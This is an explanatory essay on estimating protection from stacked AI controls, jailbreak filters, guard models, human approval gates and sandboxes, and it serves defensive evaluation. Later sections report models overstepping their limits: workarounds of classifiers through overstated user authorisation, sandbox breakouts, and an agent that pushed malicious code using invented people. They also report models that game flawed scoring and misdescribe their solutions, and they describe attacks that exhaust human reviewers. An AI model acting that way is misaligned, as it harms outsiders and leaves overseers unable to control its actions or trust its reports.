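The same reasoning applies to filters. Suppose nine in ten jailbreak attempts are crude, and each of two filters misses 1% of those. The rest are ingenious, and each filter misses 60% of them. Each filter then misses 6.9% of all attempts. Multiplying the two filters' miss rates gives a joint miss rate of 0.5%, but the true figure is 3.6%, almost all of it from ingenious attempts. If the first filter misses an attempt, the attempt was probably ingenious, so the second filter will probably miss it too.

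Another reason language models may make similar mistakes is that they learn from similar data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve language models wrote the programs instead of students. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a majority vote among five improved reliability by less than half as much as independence would have allowed. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites other research which found that models from different companies choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain. A developer who buys AI filters from two companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

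### Choosing controls with different weaknesses

Correlation can also be negative. Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that have to use different methods, and showed that this makes joint failures less likely. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the result to pairs of systems that detect intruders on a computer network. If detectors A and B miss shares Q_A and Q_B of attacks overall, and θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are their chances of missing a particular attack x, then

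chance that both miss = Q_A × Q_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive when both detectors tend to miss the same attacks, and negative when each tends to catch the attacks the other misses.

For example, suppose half of all attacks disguise the wording of a request and half hide its purpose in a story. One filter misses 20% of disguised requests and 1% of stories, and a second misses 1% of disguised requests and 20% of stories. Each misses 10.5% of attacks overall, so multiplying their overall miss rates gives 1.1%. But if their misses are independent within each type, the two together miss only 0.2%. That rate is the same for both types, so an attacker gains nothing by switching between them. If both filters instead missed 20% of disguised requests and 1% of stories, they would together miss 2% of all attacks, and 4% once attackers noticed the weakness and used only disguised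 requests.

Littlewood and Strigini advise developers to measure a control against each type of attack separately. An average over all types can't show whether two controls complement each other, and it depends on the mix of attacks, which attackers can change.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, compared similar and dissimilar controls on AI agents. One control was a list of 174 fixed rules that look for dangerous patterns in the text of an action the agent proposes. The others were AI judges, language models that read the action and decide whether to allow it. Here are the results for two pairs on 560 actions that a control ought to block:

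| Pair | Missed by each alone | Joint rate if independent | Measured joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The formula for correlated misses gives a correlation of about 0.43 between the judges and close to zero between the rules and the judge. Pairs of judges from different companies did about as well as pairs from one company in the cases where Yang had reliable records of which model had answered.

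The protection of the rules and the judge did multiply, but that result comes from only seven actions that both missed, and Yang says that the data don't establish independence. The rules also missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a set of tasks they weren't written for, such as cloud administration. And no attacker was trying to get past the controls. Someone who knew the rules could write a dangerous action that matches none of them, leaving only the judge to catch it.

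### Seven controls under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed did use attackers that adapt. When attackers do this, the claim that two controls "fail together" can mean several things:

- The same harmful requests succeed against both controls, although the attacker writes a different prompt for each.
- The same prompt gets past both controls. The formula for correlated misses describes only this case.
- An attacker succeeds against the whole set of controls working together. This is the rate that a developer needs to know.

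The strength of two controls together cannot be calculated from the strength of each alone. For every harmful request, an attacker might find a prompt that gets past either control on its own, but the combination would still be strong if every prompt that gets past one triggers the other.

The team put seven controls around Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, two small models from 2023 that are far weaker than current ones. A guard model classified prompts and answers. Two probes, which are simple classifiers, read the model's internal activity at different depths. One filter checked for improbable text, and another checked for odd strings of characters. An added instruction encouraged the model to refuse. The last control ran several slightly altered copies of a prompt and took a majority vote. For each of 100 harmful requests, a search program tailored a prompt to each control. The team ran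 every search three times with different random choices.

They also ran the search three times against Vicuna with no control and compared which requests succeeded in each run. The average correlation between runs was 0.62. Some requests are easier to get answered, so two attacks will tend to succeed on the same ones even when no control is in place. Without this comparison, a correlation of 0.6 between two controls would look like evidence of a shared weakness.

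Seven controls make 21 pairs. Five pairs had a correlation above 0.62, but none exceeded that by more than 0.026, and correlations between the three runs without a control ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. So no pair of controls failed together noticeably more often than two attacks on the bare model succeeded together. The six pairs that included the guard model had correlations of 0.11 or less, because it blocked almost everything and left few failures to compare. Among the other pairs, differences in request difficulty accounted for 71% of the correlation. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation and means the controls were far from independent.

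When the team tested every control on the same 800 attack prompts, the improbable-text filter and one of the probes had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts. The model therefore gave the same answers with either of them as with no control. Two other controls blocked only 7 and 30 prompts, while the guard model blocked 786.

The team then attacked the controls together. For comparison, they worked out a prediction from the separate attacks, counting the requests that had succeeded against every control on its own. These are the attack success rates on Vicuna, where 74% of attacks succeeded with no control:

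| Controls | Best single control | Predicted for the whole set | Measured for the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |

The six weaker controls did better together than the best of them did alone, but the improvement was less than half of what was predicted. None of the four pairs the team tested this way did better than its stronger control alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that controls interact in ways that testing them separately can't reveal.

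However, chance may explain much of the shortfall. If two attacks on the bare model each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, the formula predicts that only 67% of requests succeed in both, even though neither attack faced a control. That gap of 7 points is close to the gaps for the four pairs, which were between 7 and 9 points. A prediction that counts only the requests that succeeded every time therefore counts chance failures as protection.

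Multiplying the six attack success rates would have given a much worse prediction, 14%. Each rate already includes the model's own refusals, so multiplying them counts those refusals six times. Counting the refusals once gives 64%, much nearer to the measured 57%, mainly because five of the six controls had almost no effect.

### A control's strength depends on the attack

The guard model's results show how much a miss rate can change with the attacker. The guard model cut attack success from 74% to 3% against the search program, which built prompts from a fixed stock of sentences. The team then tried a language model that rewrote its own prompts after reading the replies. It made about a thirtieth as many attempts as the search program but got past the guard model on 19% of requests.

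Alotaibi and Ahmed note that 81% of the second attacker's attempts still failed. But 78% failed against the bare model too, so the guard model stopped few of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The comparison is a little unfair to the guard model, because attacks on a control started from prompts the team had developed against the bare model. Even so, a developer who had tested only with the search program would have used 3% in the multiplication.

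The performance of the filter for improbable text varied even more. It blocked every prompt that carried a well-known kind of nonsense suffix and none of the fluent prompts. If a developer multiplies miss rates measured on different attacks, the product doesn't give any attacker's chance of getting past all the controls.

These results may not carry over to the best-defended current systems. The experiments covered only single-message jailbreaks, and most of the controls were too weak to show what a set of strong ones could do. Stronger controls are harder to study because a correlation between failures can't be estimated when there are hardly any failures. On Llama-2, the seven controls together withstood all 300 attacks, so the team couldn't tell whether their protection multiplies on that model.

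### Testing the whole pipeline

A developer can avoid having to estimate how correlated the controls' failures are by having a red team attack all the controls together. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues built an open-source pipeline with classifiers on a model's input and output, similar to one that Anthropic uses. They report that the pipeline reduced the success rate of existing attacks to 0% on a set of requests about catastrophic misuse. An attack designed for the whole pipeline succeeded 71% of the time, although the attacker had no access to its internal workings. No estimate of correlation could have corrected the 0% figure, because the first test produced no failures to correlate.

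The effort needed to bypass several controls doesn't have to multiply either. Littlewood and Strigini consider an attacker who wants to disable several servers that back each other up. If each has its own strong password, the effort of guessing them all is proportional to the number of servers. If all of them run software with the same hidden flaw, the extra servers add almost no work. By the same reasoning, two AI controls that each take ten hours to bypass might take twenty hours together, or little more than ten if one method defeats both. They could also take far longer than twenty if whatever gets past one tends to trigger the other.

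### What another layer adds

A second control still reduces the attacks that get through whenever it catches anything the first one missed. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, it cuts the share that gets through from 10% to 5.5%, compared with 1% if the controls were independent. Littlewood and colleagues report that in every controlled experiment they knew of, systems with several versions of a program were more reliable on average than single versions. With Knight and Leveson's programs, a majority vote among three was about ten times as reliable on average as one program alone, but some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

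A new layer adds most when it catches attacks that the existing layers miss, and its own accuracy is a poor guide to that. Yang added different controls to sets of three AI judges. The fixed rules caught 17 to 28 of the dangerous actions that the judges had let through, depending on the set, while a fourth judge caught 0 to 13. An extra pack of rules for cloud computing cut the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but made no difference to the combined system because the judges already caught all the additional actions it blocked. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions by itself, but still caught two or three that each set of judges had missed.

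In those counts, an action that a control refers to a human reviewer counts as missed. If referrals count as caught, the advantage of the rules is much smaller. Adding the rules to most sets of judges then catches three more actions, while adding a fourth judge catches no more. The right way to count depends on how well the reviewers do their job.

Each added control can also block harmless requests. With no added controls, Vicuna refused 8% of the harmless prompts in Alotaibi and Ahmed's main test. With the guard model it refused 26%, and with all seven controls it refused 83%. It refused 23 of the 100 prompts with all seven controls but not with any single control. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts, it refused 398 with all seven controls. Adding the other six controls to the guard model lowered the search program's success rate only from 3% to 2%, a difference that could easily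 be due to chance.

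## Estimating the protection given by human approval

Developers often make a person the last of several controls. An approval gate makes an agent pause before certain actions until someone allows or refuses them. A harmful action can get past the gate in three ways. The agent may carry it out without asking, the reviewer may approve it despite an accurate request, or the request may mislead the reviewer about what the action does. Let

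- u = the share of harmful actions that never reach a reviewer
- d = the share of those reaching a reviewer whose request is misleading
- m = the share of accurately described harmful actions that the reviewer approves

If a misled reviewer always approves, then

share of harmful actions that pass = 1 − (1 − u)(1 − d)(1 − m)

Multiplying is safe here because each rate covers only the actions that reached that step, though it often isn't safe for stacked controls. With invented values of 20%, 10% and 30%, about half of all harmful actions pass. Even if the reviewer rejected every accurately described harmful action, 28% of all harmful actions would still pass.

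### Actions that never reach the reviewer

Most approval gates are designed to skip most actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, inside the company. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval, but a second model reviewed them instead. It approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so only three cases reached a person. *Claude Code sandboxing* reports that sandboxing alone cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84% in Anthropic's internal testing.

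These figures measure how much less often the agent interrupts people, but u depends on how many harmful actions no person sees. OpenAI's automatic reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped its task, though it never examines what happens inside the sandbox.

Users also switch approval off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks disabled, and that 62% of users had at some point disabled them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that automatic approval, enabled in the user's settings, contributed to 80 of them. These reports cover only cases that went wrong, so a failure rate can't be calculated from them.

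When a model decides which actions need a person's approval, its mistakes add to u. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave three coding agents routine jobs such as deleting old files, and recorded each action that went beyond what the user was entitled to change. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24 such actions, Qwen Code's 28 of 35 and Codex's 78 of 84. For 132 of the 143 actions, neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read contained the rule that the action broke. When the team added a sentence stating whose files the agent could touch, the checkers approved 8% to 26% of those actions. Human review has an advantage here, because a person who knows which files are theirs might have caught many of these actions without the extra sentence.

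Anthropic reports that an earlier version of its classifier had a lower miss rate, missing 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

### Harmful requests that people approve

Anthropic reported early in 2026 that users approve 93% of Claude Code requests, and by August it reported 97%. We can't calculate m from either figure. If 1% of requests were harmful, reviewers who refused 3% of all requests could be catching every harmful one or none. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work, so they do not approve everything automatically. But people reject plans for many reasons besides danger.

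Researchers can measure the protection from human approval directly by planting a known harmful request among those a person reviews. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, testers stopped about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands at any point in a session. The comparison somewhat favours the classifier, because the testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose. Fatigue may not be the only cause of the fall from 17% to 5%. For example, people who click quickly may have got through more requests. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the classifier the default.

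Older research on security warnings found similar behaviour, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarises three studies. Felt and colleagues (2012) found that few people paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) found that people tend to accept a consent box without thinking if it resembles ones they have seen many times. This is habituation, in which a repeated signal gradually stops drawing attention. Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design, so habituation varies between gates.

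### Rare targets

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they aren't tired. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in which volunteers searched simulated baggage, and the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. The effect is even larger for extremely rare items. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

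Experts also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% missed in normal work, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

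*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that when targets are rare, people demand stronger evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things doesn't consistently decline. Smaller studies reported larger shifts in how much evidence people demanded, so the published average may be too high. Few studies used targets rarer than 1%.

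This may not carry over to approval gates. Reading a command is more like sorting items into categories than searching a picture, and Caruso and colleagues cite sorting experiments in which people who received no feedback began to include milder cases in a category as it became rarer, the opposite of what happens in visual search. People who received feedback after each item became more reluctant to use the category, as in visual search. Nobody tells the user of a coding agent whether each approval was right, but the user sees that nothing bad follows from almost all of them, which may have the same effect as feedback.

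### One reviewer in three settings

The following example combines rarity and fatigue. Suppose each request gives the reviewer an impression of danger that can be scored as a number. Scores for harmless requests average 0 and those for harmful ones average 3, both following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer refuses any request above a threshold. The threshold that produces the fewest mistakes is

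1.5 + ln(harmless requests per harmful request) / 3

As harmful requests become rarer, a larger share of the alarming-looking requests are harmless. Suppose the reviewer reads every request when there are 20 a day, but approves half of them unread when there are 200.

| Setting | Requests a day | Harmful requests | Missed when read | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 20 | 1 in 2 | 7% | 7% |
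| Quiet job | 20 | 1 in 100 | 51% | 51% |
| Busy job | 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 79% | 89% |

The reviewer is equally good at recognising danger in all three rows. Each job brings one harmful request every five days, or 50 in a working year. About 26 of these get through in the quiet job and 45 in the busy one, whereas a developer relying on the test would expect about three.

The reviewer has good reason to be less strict at work than in the test, because applying the test's threshold to 200 requests a day would mean refusing about 13 harmless ones. A reviewer who considered a missed danger much worse than a false alarm would use a lower threshold for refusing and miss fewer harmful requests. The rise from 7% to 51% is larger than the fourfold rise in the 2005 experiment, so the example probably exaggerates how far real people adjust. Even so, a test in which half the cases are harmful would make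 the gate look more effective than it is.

### Misleading requests

A careful reviewer can judge only what the request shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 31 of its 290 reports partly to requests that showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. Even a complete description may not be enough, because an action that is harmless by itself can be harmful after earlier steps, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out.

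An agent that an attacker has taken over can also mislead its user. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing between job applicants, to do with an agent like this. Only 8.6% noticed the deception, and in some scenarios experts in the field did worse than other people. The study tested whether people noticed deception during a whole task, not whether they approved a particular request, so the 8.6% doesn't measure d or m.

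Anthropic hides Claude's explanations from its classifier so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. When Anthropic included them along with the results of earlier actions, the classifier was worse at catching cases where Claude had overstepped. A human user normally reads those explanations before deciding whether to approve an action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, suggests showing a preview of the action's effects instead, but presents the benefit as a hypothesis for others to test.

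### How attackers exploit a gate

An attacker who controls what the agent reads may be able to raise all three rates. Steering the agent towards actions that need no approval raises u, and disguising an action's effects raises d. Surrounding a harmful request with many harmless ones raises m, because it tires the reviewer and makes harmful requests a smaller share of what they see.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated the last of these. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the gate sent 88% of routine actions for review, a harmful action hidden among 50 harmless ones got through 40% of the time. When the gate sent only 26%, the attack failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions. These results depend on how quickly the reviewer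 tires, which Turan assumed rather than measured in people.

An agent may keep trying after a reviewer refuses its request. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner describes refusing several requests, after which the agent continued by another route. If a reviewer misses 30% of harmful requests and each try is independent, an agent that tries up to three times will get a harmful request approved 66% of the time. OpenAI therefore stops Codex automatically after repeated refusals.

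### Testing with planted cases

Each of the three rates needs a different test. To estimate how many harmful actions reach a reviewer, a developer can plant some in the agent's work with their effects disabled. To estimate how many requests are misleading, the developer can compare a sample of requests with what the actions do. To estimate how many harmful requests reviewers miss, the developer can plant accurately described ones among their normal work, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms, and make sure that approving one does nothing.

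The test has to be large because the planted cases have to be rare. Planting 100 harmful requests at a rate of one in 1,000 takes 100,000 requests, which 200 users could review in ten working days at 50 requests each per day. If the users miss 80 of the 100, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 71% to 87%. When real harm is too rare to imitate, the developer can test at several rates and see how quickly the miss rate rises as the planted cases become rarer.

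Planted cases can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Airport scanners in many countries project false images of weapons into real bags and tell the screener afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a similar method on 102 students looking for a rare letter. Adding 50 planted targets with feedback to 250 ordinary trials helped the students find more of the ordinary targets. Later experiments showed that the improvement was mainly for targets that resembled the planted ones. A developer who runs such a test for a month should expect the miss rate to rise again afterwards. Planting cases permanently, as airports do, may give some protection, but mostly against harms similar to the planted ones.

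### Whether fewer requests protect more

If reviewers tire and miss rare harms, asking for their approval less often might stop more harm. In Turan's simulation, 57% of dangerous actions got through when every action was sent for review, but 42% got through when only 64% of actions were sent.

Whether sending reviewers fewer requests improves protection depends on how well the developer chooses those requests. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. If a filter sent them only half of the dangerous commands but far fewer harmless ones, they would have to stop more than 27% of the dangerous commands they saw to improve on that result. If the filter sent them only 7% of the dangerous commands, the share of out-of-scope actions that Codex's checker blocked in tests by Yang and colleagues, even perfect reviewers would stop fewer than before.

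The one experiment that varied the number of approval requests found no benefit from reducing it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who decided on all 18 blocked 59.6% of the seven overreaching actions. A second group decided on only ten, because a model had approved eight harmless ones, and blocked 53.9%. A third group wrote their own rules in advance, saw about 11 requests each, and blocked about 40%. They mostly chose the rule "ask me", then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

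Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so Yan's study is weak evidence about a programmer who sees hundreds. Some of the seven actions were mild, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, and people may have approved them because they didn't mind. Even so, the second group did no better than the first, though 70% of its requests were overreaching, compared with 39% of the first group's, and the rare-target effect should make people better at spotting overreach when it is more common.

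Anthropic's data from real use support asking users for approval less often. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those where the classifier decided. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

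## When the model itself is the adversary

So far the attacker has been a person, but a model can also work against a control with no outsider involved. An agent stuck on a difficult job may look for a way round whatever is blocking it, even if it has no harmful goal. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started other agents with their permission checks switched off. The model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases, which made up less than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored.

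A model is harder to test than a criminal. It may recognise the test and behave better than usual, or hide how much it can do. Thousands of copies may make the same choice at once, and the model may have learned in training what the control detects.

### Attempts and failures

For a single task, the risk is the product of two factors:

probability of harm = probability that the model attempts it × probability that the control fails, given an attempt

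An attempt is any action that would do harm if nothing stopped it, whatever the model's reason for taking it. Suppose an agent carries out a million tasks a year and tries to leave its sandbox in one out of every 10,000, which makes 100 attempts. If the sandbox fails 1% of the time, one attempt succeeds, and if it fails half the time, 50 do, even though the attempt rate is the same.

Testers can learn how often a model tries to escape its sandbox by watching it work, or by giving it an opening and seeing whether the model takes it. They can learn how well the sandbox holds only from escape attempts. If a model completes 1,000 test runs without trying to get out, the result would be the same even with a sandbox that didn't work at all. If it tries three times and fails each time, the testers have only three observations of the sandbox. At the usual 95% confidence level, those are compatible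 with a sandbox that fails on as many as 63% of attempts.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separately assesses how likely the company's models are to be misaligned, meaning disposed to act against their developer's intentions, and whether Anthropic would prevent the harm if they were. The report concludes that the worst case, severe misalignment that is hidden and affects everything the model does, is very unlikely to exist, but that if it did, Anthropic would be only "somewhat likely" to avert a catastrophe. The reassurance about this case therefore depends mostly on such misalignment being unlikely, and part of the evidence for that is the company's own testing. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

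The factors can also depend on each other, because a model can choose when to make an attempt. Suppose one machine in 200 has a flaw in its sandbox. A model that tries to escape on every hundredth task, regardless of the machine, succeeds in 0.005% of tasks. Another model checks for the flaw first and tries only where it finds it. If its checks are always right, it makes half as many attempts and escapes 100 times as often. A low attempt rate can therefore mean that a model tries only when it is likely to succeed. Anthropic tests whether its models can deliberately take an action very rarely, an ability that would let a model appear safe through thousands of test runs.

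Monitoring of real use counts only the attempts that someone notices, so if Anthropic's monitors caught one workaround in five, the true rate would be five times the reported rate. Testers can estimate the share of attempts a monitor misses by trying attacks on it, but the estimate depends on how well they prepared those attacks.

### A sandbox with openings left in it

In November 2026 Anthropic reported how often its models, when tested in a deliberately weakened sandbox, used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5 in 39%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

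Weakening the sandbox brings the second factor close to one, so the result mostly reflects the first, the model's willingness. The measure is imperfect because a model that looked for an opening and failed to find one would count as well behaved. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is too small to rank the two newer models. The fall from 39% is large, and good news if it carries over to real work.

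These figures don't show how often any of the models would get out of a full-strength sandbox. Newer models tend to be better hackers, so they may succeed more often even as they make fewer attempts. Suppose that Mythos 5 would succeed in 1% of its attempts against a full-strength sandbox and Mythos 5.2 in 20% (both figures are invented). The older model would then get out in 0.39% of scenarios and the newer one in 0.62%, despite making a twelfth as many attempts. The newer model would get out less often than the older one only if its success rate stayed below about 13%.

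### The incident at AISI

AISI's testing produced the clearest public case of agents overstepping a task to the detriment of real people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing hacking skills. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full capabilities. It had also given the agents internet access, mainly so they could download tools.

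On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. They found that an agent had submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused. The agent had also contacted other people directly, trying to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but the activity had started on 25 July.

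AISI then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 actions that went beyond the task. Combined with the count in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its figures break down as follows:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

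Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of its runs, a very high attempt rate, but the conditions encouraged it. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete within the agent's remit. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had assumed that models with alignment training wouldn't need this instruction. These conditions don't fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the agent overstepped even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

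The incident provides almost no evidence about the strength of AISI's sandbox, because no agent tried to break out of it. The agents reached outsiders through a connection that the sandbox allowed. AISI found no resulting harm, but it credits this largely to alert people and says that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases. The lack of harm shouldn't be counted as a success for sandboxing, because it was the result of the maintainer's work.

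AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), after making three changes:

- Its staff now have to justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default in cyber tests, and finer network controls limit what the agent can reach.
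- Monitoring follows each evaluation as it runs and can block actions outside the task. In July the alert had come from general security monitoring after the fact.
- The design of a test starts from the assumption that the model may exceed its remit. Testers also check that the intended solution works.

Making sure a task is solvable should reduce the first factor, while the network controls and monitoring reduce the second. In its later analysis of the incident, AISI (2026) insists that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. It also looked for older cases it might have missed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations, containing nearly four million messages.

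### Attacking the sandbox on purpose

A well-behaved model tries to escape a sandbox too rarely to reveal much about the sandbox's security, so testers can instruct a capable model to attack it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the boundaries around models in training. The attacking agents escaped hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to keep a program away from the real one. They also found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models with stronger defences, including entirely offline environments.

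AISI had also used virtual machines to isolate its agents, and none of the agents tried to escape from one. OpenAI told its agents to try to escape from its own virtual machines, and they succeeded. This result shows that the absence of escapes in July was little evidence that AISI's machines were secure. It doesn't show that they were weak, because the two set-ups surely differ in detail.

The results of such an exercise go out of date quickly because the developer fixes whatever the attackers find, so their success rate applies to a sandbox that no longer exists. If a second round finds no way to break the new sandbox, that is only limited evidence that it is secure. The attacking model, like a human red team, also has to be as capable as the attackers it stands in for. For a developer's newest model, the only capable enough attacker may be the model itself, and the test would then depend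 on that model trying its best.

### Models that recognise tests

Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out, without being told, that it was taking the BrowseComp benchmark, and decrypted the answers. BrowseComp asks models to find obscure facts on the web. Recognising the test raised the model's measured score, but a model that recognises a safety test could hide bad behaviour.

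Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict.

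A model can mention that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility, or act on it without mentioning it, so Anthropic also examines the model's internal activity. An automated investigator studies each transcript of a behavioural audit with tools that read this activity, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far awareness of a test was present. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness seemed to shape a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

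Without that estimate, a measured attempt rate is hard to interpret. Let r be the share of test scenarios that the model takes for tests, a its attempt rate in those, and b its attempt rate in scenarios that it takes for real. Then

measured rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose that r is 90% and the measured rate is 3%. If the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, b is also 3%. If it never makes an attempt when it suspects a test, b is 30%. If it makes attempts only when it believes nothing is real, b is zero. The measured rate is consistent with all three values of b, which is the quantity that matters most for predicting real use. A model that wrongly suspects tests during real work would show some of its test behaviour there, which helps if it behaves better in tests.

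Suspecting a test does not necessarily make a model behave better. AISI couldn't determine how far the agent in its incident thought it was in a fictional scenario, and a model might well be bolder with people it thinks are imaginary. Anthropic has investigated incidents in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. A model that correctly recognises a test can still be wrong about whether its actions have real consequences.

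*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured the effect directly in a small experiment using a honeypot, a task with a tempting and obvious way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same sentence barely changed Fable 5.1's cheating rate, which went from 57% to 53%. The 34% may underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheats when unobserved, because the model may have suspected a test even without the added sentence.

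Across all the honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression is that it lies and exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does. That would mean the model has mostly learned to avoid obvious traps. peralice nearly missed some of the cheating, because the model had described its solutions inaccurately and the automated grader's correct warnings looked like false alarms. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Even so, comparing behavior with and without a cue takes little work, and developers could do it on their own sandbox tests.

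XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why models newer than Mythos 5 behave better. The possible explanations are better training and greater awareness of being tested. The fall from 39% to 3.1% in the weakened sandbox probably reflects a real fall in the first factor if training is responsible, but some or all of it could disappear in real use if the cause is awareness.

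### Holding back ability

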